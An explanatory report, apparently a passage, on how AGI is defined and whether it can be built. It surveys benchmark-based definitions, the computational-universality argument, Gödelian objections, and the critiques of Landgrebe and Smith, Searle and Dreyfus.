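# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is achievable, and why some builders consider it necessary

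## What the claim says and what would count as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that can do the range of mental work people can do, such as calculating, planning, writing, designing and learning a new trade. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, came up with it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and the few researchers around him used the term to urge their field to aim again at thinking machines, and not only at narrow AI, meaning systems made for one task or field, such as playing chess or predicting the structure of proteins. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the term has since guided trillions of dollars of investment and that its meaning has shifted.

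The companies, founders, researchers and funders who aim to create AGI usually make two claims: that people can build it, and that they should, or at least must. One can accept either claim and reject the other. The 2023 essay *Keep the Future Human* treats AGI as something companies may well succeed in building, and argues for that reason that they should stop. Someone else might want a machine that could do the work of a thousand medical researchers but doubt that anyone knows how to build one. The first claim rests on facts about computation, engineering and money, while the second also requires a view about what is worth having and what risks are worth running.

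### Some terms from computing

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, and so can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. Whether a laptop can play chess or translate Finnish therefore depends on its program, speed and memory, and neither task needs a new kind of machine.

Most of the programs discussed here are neural networks, which consist of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Large networks have many billions of weights, which a training program sets automatically. The program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes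 them all slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

A large language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. To produce an answer, the model predicts one word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Predicting well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. In reinforcement learning, a different training method, the system tries something, such as a move in a game or a solution to a programming problem, and receives a score. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models after the word-prediction stage.

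The unit of computation here is the FLOP, which is one operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a training run. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, does 10^21 FLOP in total.

### Definitions by work and by skill

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without any skill at tasks that nobody pays for. The definition is demanding in other respects. The system has to work with little supervision and outperform people at most paid work, whereas several other definitions require only human-level performance. The charter doesn't specify whether this work includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which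 makes a large difference to what the system must be able to do. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, suspect that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, because the company shut its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, so a definition that requires the economic value to have been produced depends partly on what society allows, as well as on the system's abilities.

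OpenAI's wording has varied. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous" ones. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which drops the reference to work, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the mission without defining AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a contractual definition in leaked documents, in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit can be counted, but it is a poor sign of generality, and Fletcher and Khan note that such a threshold can reward a company for delay or for staying vague about what its systems can do. They also report a more careful economic test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing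 it is an AI, and what Mann prefers to call "transformative AI" arrives when agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start from a different complaint, which is that people run together how many things a system can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. So Morris and colleagues drew a grid. One axis is breadth, either narrow or general, where "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks and includes learning new skills. The other is performance, measured mostly against adults who have the skill in question:

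| Level | Performance | General systems at this level, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | none |

The grid is useful because rival definitions fit onto it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that view at Emerging. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, belongs at Competent. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to Virtuoso. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions can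 be three levels apart. No level requires consciousness or humanlike understanding, since Morris and colleagues count only what a system can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticize DeepMind's grid for treating generality as all or nothing, when some systems are plainly more general than others. A more practical problem, which Morris and colleagues concede, is that placing a system on the grid unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks that did not exist.

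In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, proposed a way to build such a set. They list ten mental faculties, among them perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose giving people and machines the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no single grade. The human comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. That group is easier to beat than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023, at least on tasks that take training. However, a high score in one faculty cannot make up for a low score in another. The proposal is still mostly a plan, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

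### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did put numbers on actual systems. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". For the details they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test results. It gives them ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. Their results date from October 2025:

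| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | inferring an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
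| Long-term memory retrieval | producing known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | reading a chart, finding a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reaction time, quick comparison | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its release led NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to suggest in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition or a test.

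Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill and professional know-how, which matter a great deal to employers, so a system could score 100 and be unable to do a tax lawyer's job on its first day. They also give one of the hundred points to rhythm, which employers rarely care about, so a system that did most of the world's paid work but could not follow a rhythm would score no higher than 99. They admit that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 with no points for long-term storage and be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also chose equal weights, and different weights would give different totals.

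Researchers disagree more deeply about whether workarounds should count. Developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it huge amounts of text with each request, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they hide the weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, much as one might let a person use a notebook. They grant that, awkwardly, a model then counts as more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. If only results matter, a workaround that works ought to count. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the memory workaround does not work well enough, because it fails on jobs that take days or weeks of accumulated experience. That reply depends on how well current workarounds perform, so better ones would weaken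 it.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that present systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, or under François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive because evidence that machines were replacing workers was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it fairly shows why new results do not end the argument over whether AGI has arrived.

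One response is to drop the term "AGI". Hendrycks did this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before he published a definition. They preferred to watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as expert virology or fully automatic AI research, because a system that can't fold clothes might fall short of "AGI" but could still threaten national security. That seems sensible for safety policy, but it helps less with the question of whether people can build a machine with the human range of abilities, since that question concerns the whole range rather than particular abilities.

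### General with respect to which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things: the family of tasks (T), how often each task comes up (a probability distribution, μ), how to score performance (Π), and what resources the system may use (a budget, B, of computation, memory, examples, time and outside tools). Majumdar writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning "system A is AGI relative to these". One of his nine conditions, breadth, requires that on a task drawn at random from μ, A has at least a 1 − δ chance of scoring θ or higher within budget B, where θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated failure rate.

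He then goes through the usual one-sentence definitions. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans or what tools they can use, and people are bad at some tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic. No computer can meet the standard "able to solve any problem", because mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data.

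Majumdar's central result is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. The result is correct but close to trivial, since it holds for any skill measured by an average. He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can undo the property, but his proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Arbitrarily small changes are enough only when the system is already at that rate. Suppose the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system fails on 1% of tasks. If tasks it cannot do replace 10% of the mix, its failure rate rises to 10.9% and it no longer qualifies. If they replace 3%, the rate is just under 4% and it still qualifies.

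None of this shows that AGI is out of reach. The no-free-lunch average covers every conceivable pattern, most of them pure noise, and a machine for human work needs only the patterns found in that work. Majumdar does establish that anyone who claims AGI has arrived should list the tasks they mean. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports that Elon Musk took a mathematical proof produced with an AI system as a sign that superintelligence (a machine far better than people at nearly all mental work) was here. The computer scientist Yann LeCun answered that machines still cannot learn to drive as a 17-year-old does. Each could be right about the tasks he had in mind.

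### Senses of "achievable"

AGI is possible in principle if nothing in physics or mathematics rules it out, no matter how many resources it would take. A design that needed the entire energy output of a star would still count. Brockman and Sutskever appeal to this sense of possibility when they quote the founding conjecture of AI research, that a machine can be made to simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence.

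AGI is affordable if someone can pay to build and run it. The definitions treat cost very differently. A machine that did a clerk's work at a thousand times the clerk's wage could rank high on DeepMind's grid and have almost no effect. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

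Another question is whether larger and better-trained versions of today's neural networks would be enough to reach AGI without some new idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029. But he has also named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about whether solving these problems will take a new method or more of the current one.

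People often cite evidence that AGI is achievable in one sense to support the claim that it is achievable in another. A proof that a computer could simulate a brain would not show how much the electricity would cost. Showing that language models will stall gives a reason to expect AGI later or by another route, but not to think it impossible. AGI is achievable in practice if people can build it with resources and methods that they have or can expect to have. This is a much stronger claim than possibility in principle, but it does not require that today's methods suffice.

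### Senses of "necessary"

Sometimes "necessary" means sure to happen. Calling AGI necessary in this sense predicts it without recommending it. Fletcher and Khan warn against assuming that AGI is inevitable. They regard today's systems as the product of particular business models, investments and political priorities, any of which might have been different.

More often builders mean that AGI is needed for some goal. Altman writes of universal prosperity and new scientific discovery, and expects AI to give people more than steam engines or electricity did. Such an argument depends on exactly what the goal requires and whether something other than AGI would serve it as well. OpenAI states in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" for influencing how AGI affects society. That is a reason for OpenAI to be among the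 leaders if AGI is coming, but not a reason to want AGI to come. The charter also commits the company to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival gets close first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a related argument that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. This supports having capable models to study, but those models need not be AGI.

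In the most demanding sense, calling AGI necessary means that people have a moral duty to build it. Even if AGI would serve a useful goal, this duty follows only if the goal is itself obligatory, no acceptable alternative would reach it, and the risks do not outweigh it. AGI must also be achievable in practice, since nobody has a duty to do what nobody can do. The moral sense is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is sure to happen, because if AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides, people have no duty to bring it about and can only have duties about who builds it and how carefully.

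## The argument from physics and computation

The most general argument that people can build AGI does not depend on any existing AI system. It rests on the claims that a brain is a physical object and that computers can imitate physical objects:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes, given enough time and memory.
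3. Intelligent behaviour depends on what the brain does, so an accurate simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would behave as intelligently as the brain.
4. Therefore a universal computer with the right program can behave as intelligently as a person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics have disputed every premise, and some who accept the physics still deny that anyone will ever write the program.

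In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner, exchanging typed messages, could tell a machine from a person. He pointed out that digital computers are universal, so the task is to find the right program. He admitted that the nervous system is not a digital machine, because a tiny difference in the size of a nerve impulse can matter. But he argued that a digital computer could imitate such a system closely enough that the questioner would not notice.

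The physicist David Deutsch states the argument in its most general form in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He writes that AGI must be possible because of the universality of computation. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can be programmed to imitate, in arbitrarily fine detail, anything the laws of physics require an object to do.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version that he calls the emulation argument. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI of at least human level. He concludes that such AI will exist before long, which he takes to mean within centuries, unless something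 such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban keeps people from using the capacity. This is still a stronger claim than Deutsch's, which could be true even if no civilisation ever had a computer big enough to run the program. Chalmers's argument requires people to obtain the computer, the program and the knowledge of the brain that goes into it. He supports the premise about capacity by claiming that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and that any machine can be emulated by simulating them closely enough. Those claims show at most that an emulation is possible in principle. He also points out that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit, but this is an extrapolation that physics does not guarantee.

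### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

Fewer critics reject the first premise than one might expect. Chalmers supports it by observing that every organ in biology appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. He thinks denying this of the brain goes most naturally with dualism, the view that the mind is separate from matter. Several well-known opponents of AGI are not dualists. The brain constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so a useful simulation would also need something to see and hear, which cameras and microphones can supply.

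The second premise is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), it holds that people can build a machine that simulates any physical process to arbitrary accuracy. The principle is easy to confuse with an older and safer claim, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the 1930s. They proposed that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, can do any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. Deutsch's principle goes further because it also covers physical processes such as storms and the workings of a liver.

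In a longer version of his essay, quoted in the post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says the universality of computation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who think AGI is impossible, call the principle a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each physical theory has its own version of the principle, which may be true for one theory and false for another. A proof can therefore show at most that a computer can simulate the world as quantum theory describes it. It can't show that quantum theory describes the real world completely, and physicists still lack an accepted theory that combines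 it with gravity.

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) separates three claims that often go under one name. The strongest is that every physical aspect of every real system is computable. A weaker claim is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and the weakest concerns only the functions that physical computing devices compute. According to the paper, nobody knows which of the three, if any, is correct. However, the case for AGI requires only that brains, rather than all physical systems, can be simulated to the accuracy that matters for behaviour.

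To defeat even this argument, a critic would have to find something in the brain that no Turing machine can imitate. According to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), this would have to be a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to a problem that no program can solve. No one has demonstrated such a process. A computer can simulate a system even if no program can answer every question about it. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), yet a universal computer can run each of those programs step by step. Likewise, there may be questions about a brain's distant future that no computation could settle, even if a computer could imitate the brain perfectly well from one moment to the next.

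Quantum physics affects how much computation a simulation needs more than whether it is possible in principle. Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer because an ordinary one could not satisfy his principle in the strict sense he intended. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, but the time needed grows exponentially. The direct method for n particles with two states each keeps track of 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A simulation of that size still counts as possible in principle. Deutsch doubts that the brain relies on quantum computation, and reports that most researchers in his field doubt it too. If they are right, a far less detailed simulation would be enough.

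An old objection to the third premise is that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that sometimes an emulation is the real thing, particularly where the product is information. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. Most of the work mentioned in definitions of AGI is of this kind, and a client who receives a correct tax return has no reason to care that a simulated accountant prepared it. However, the four steps do not rule out a simulation that is too slow to be useful.

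### Gödel's theorem and the mind

J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that no computer can match the human mind. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions (axioms) and rules for deriving further statements. The rules are so exact that a clerk could check every step without understanding it. A formal system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial.

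In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a kind of arithmetic. F would then prove both G and its denial, which would make it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

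Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, builds on this as follows:

1. A machine has a finite stock of built-in assumptions and definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot. The same goes for any other machine, and so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

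An obvious repair is to add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine corresponds to a new formal system with its own unprovable statement. Lucas argues that even a machine with a rule that keeps adding such statements forever will have one it cannot prove. Turing had anticipated the argument in 1950 and was unimpressed. He wrote that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas answers that his question is whether the mind is a machine, not which is superior. To show that it is, he says, someone must name a particular machine, and whichever one they name, he can find something that a mind can do and that machine cannot.

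The weak step is the third. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, a person must know that F is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F captures a mathematician's reasoning, as mechanists believe, she would have to establish her own consistency to assert G, and she can't do that any more than the machine can. This objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* puts consistency first in its list of objections. Lucas saw the difficulty and granted that there is "no absolute proof" that the machine is consistent.

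Panu Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, argues that the real problem with Lucas's argument is that it needs people to recognise the consistency of *any* consistent system they are shown, which would be a miraculous power. He thinks doubts about whether people are consistent miss this problem, since what people can prove with mathematical certainty may well be consistent by definition. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it is added as an axiom to a very weak system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, a finite calculation will find it, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture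 by inspecting this one, and no mathematician can.

People are confident that simple arithmetic is consistent, less confident about the strongest versions of set theory, and may have no idea about an unfamiliar and very complex system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) briefly restates Lucas's argument and says that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems. That is plausible, but the argument requires that they can do so for all formal systems, including the one, if there is one, that captures human mathematics.

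Lucas can reply that informal arguments outside the system may convince us of its consistency. Raatikainen argues that this does not help. If the informal arguments are less than certain, a machine could have uncertain beliefs too. If they are certain but in principle cannot be formalized, Lucas needs a separate reason to believe such arguments exist, because Gödel's theorems provide none. Raatikainen concedes that Gödel's results refute one form of mechanism, in which people know with mathematical certainty both that their minds are equivalent to a specified system F and that F is consistent. But a mechanist can instead think that some unspecified system captures human mathematics, or have ordinary scientific evidence for a particular one.

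Penrose later offered a variant that starts from the thinker's own reliability. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I then know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, so I can do something F′ cannot, and F therefore does not capture my powers of reasoning. The variant has the same gap, since "I know that I am sound" assumes even more than consistency, and nobody has proved it. The logician Martin Davis answered Penrose with technical arguments. According to the overview *Martin Davis* (2025), he was a mechanist, but he thought that Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute" for either side on whether the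 mind is a computer.

A newer objection would remove the supposed blind spot. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the sentence logicians normally use to express consistency is stronger than necessary, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in another sense, which the paper traces to the mathematician David Hilbert. Gödel's theorem still holds, because the usual sentence remains unprovable. The newer objection works only if this other sense is the one that matters, which logicians may well dispute. The standard objection to Lucas does not depend on the newer one.

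Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would do little to rule out AGI. Lucas expects people to build machines that can reproduce any given piece of mental behaviour and outdo people at much of it, and he calls the question a machine cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". No definition of AGI in use requires a system to recognise that its own Gödel statement is true. Chalmers adds that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. This reply keeps AGI possible but gives up the premise that a universal computer can simulate a brain.

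### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Another objection accepts the physics but denies that anyone can obtain the program. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of people, and that the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. In their view, this requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They argue that AGI is impossible because no one can build such a model of a complex system, and the human nervous system is one. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that even a machine with the general abilities of a crow can never be built.

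A complex system, as they define it, has parts that act on one another, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently depending on context, and has a range of possible states that keeps changing. Their October 2026 paper describes the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who throws a die a million times gets about the same average as a million people who throw once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

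Their example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round that is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. Starting from $100:

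| Rounds | Average over all gamblers | Gambler with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky gamblers keep the average high, while nearly everyone else goes broke. Advice based only on the average would be terrible for the typical player.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. A developer estimates a network's errors in use by measuring its errors on a sample of data. The estimate is reliable only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the sample, with the same sorts of case in the same proportions. They argue that human behaviour and the human world are non-ergodic, so later data will always differ from the training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

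The example does not support so strong a conclusion. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet it is very easy to model, as the table shows. Its odds never change, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and work out the prospects of the average and of the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, where they think the recurrent patterns are missing. Their argument therefore depends on those patterns being missing, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. Having no guarantee of success also does not make failure certain. Most people who learned to drive in Leeds manage in Naples, although they have no guarantee that they will.

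They have three answers to the argument from physics. The first is that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is unproven. The second, more important answer is that a simulation needs the equations that govern the system and its exact initial state, and for a brain, with roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, no one has those equations or could measure that state. The third is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

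The third answer sets too high a standard. A brain does not predict its environment perfectly either, and a copy that coped with surprises as well as the original would be intelligent enough. The second answer is sound, but it concerns what is achievable in practice, not what is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", and they accept that their view is compatible with a simulation being possible in principle. As strict materialists, they also do not suggest that intelligence involves anything non-physical. Their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible therefore means that people will never have the models, which does not refute the four-step argument.

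Landgrebe and Smith deal more successfully with another argument for AGI, which appeals to the universal approximation theorem. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, provided the layer is large enough. Some enthusiasts infer that if intelligence is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can have it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data will ever find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed target and a limited range of inputs, while the situations people deal with keep changing. Both points are right, so showing that networks *can learn* to be intelligent requires other evidence.

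### Does AGI need a perfect model of a brain?

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, disputes the premise that emulating the nervous system is the only way to build AGI. In his terms, one system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever means, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Nor, in his view, would a machine have to match any one person exactly. People differ, so there is no generic brain to copy, and the machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

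Rapaport then asks whether Landgrebe and Smith mean an epistemic "cannot", that nobody now knows a way to model complex systems, or a logical "cannot", that no way could ever exist. Logicians have established a logical "cannot" for the halting problem by assuming that a program solves it and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, which relies largely on the failures of existing methods and uses phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". Landgrebe and Smith do argue that a new kind of mathematics would have to go further than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such an advance. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton could have said much the same about calculus. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails because well-established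 laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, while no comparable law rules out AGI.

Rapaport also argues that people, like machines, rely on partial models. Any model leaves things out, and a creature that took everything into account could not act. A balloonist, for example, doesn't track the atoms in the balloon. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough for most purposes, but Landgrebe and Smith want it to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon, which ignores rockets. The possible alternatives he mentions include combining neural networks with explicitly programmed common sense, or following Turing's suggestion to start with a child machine and educate it.

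This reply succeeds against the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't guarantee that a partial model will work. A perfect simulation of a brain would certainly behave like a brain, whereas a partial model might leave out something essential. Whether a good enough partial model exists is a question for experiment. Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models that capture, for example, mostly correct syntax, and they deny that such models can reach the whole of human ability. (They also dispute the benchmark scores that suggest otherwise, while conceding that bad benchmarks would not prove their own thesis.) Their record on language gives some reason for caution. In the 2023 book they wrote that people could not even begin to collect the data for training a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation taken as a whole. A year later Rapaport, who does not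 believe that ChatGPT understands anything, thought it arguably did respond that way.

### Searle and Dreyfus

Lists of people who said AI was impossible often include John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus alongside Lucas and Penrose. Searle's objection concerns understanding. In the Chinese room thought experiment, which he described in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out whatever the book prescribes, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs one without understanding Chinese.

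Searle's thought experiment assumes that the answers are good. If he is right, a machine could pass every test of behaviour and still lack a mind. That would matter a great deal for whether it could suffer or deserve rights, but the machine could still do the work. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong about the mind as well, though for his own argument he defines intelligence in terms of behaviour. He observes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This report also defines AGI by behaviour. Deutsch would not be satisfied with that definition, because he thinks an AGI would be a person, with a person's rights.

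Searle also objected that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, after earlier generations' steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that the universality of computers is not a metaphor. He takes it to follow from known physics that a computer can imitate every other physical object, which nobody ever showed of a steam engine. His reply depends on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, but it does identify a real difference between computers and steam engines.

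In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus criticised the method most AI researchers then used, which was to write programs that stored facts as symbols and drew conclusions by explicit logical rules. He argued that people can put into logical form only the end product of a small part of their mental activity, and that the skill behind it does not consist of rules a programmer could write down. Landgrebe and Smith think he was right about this. The later turn to neural networks, which rely on trained weights and contain no rule that defines a chair, also suggests that he was.

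Such a network still runs on an ordinary computer that follows exact rules, but these are rules for arithmetic, not rules about chairs. Dreyfus can therefore be right about thinking and the simulation premise can still be true. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of roughly this kind, working below the level of symbols. Dreyfus's critique is evidence that one research programme would fail, but we can infer little from it alone about the programmes that replaced it.

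### Possible in principle

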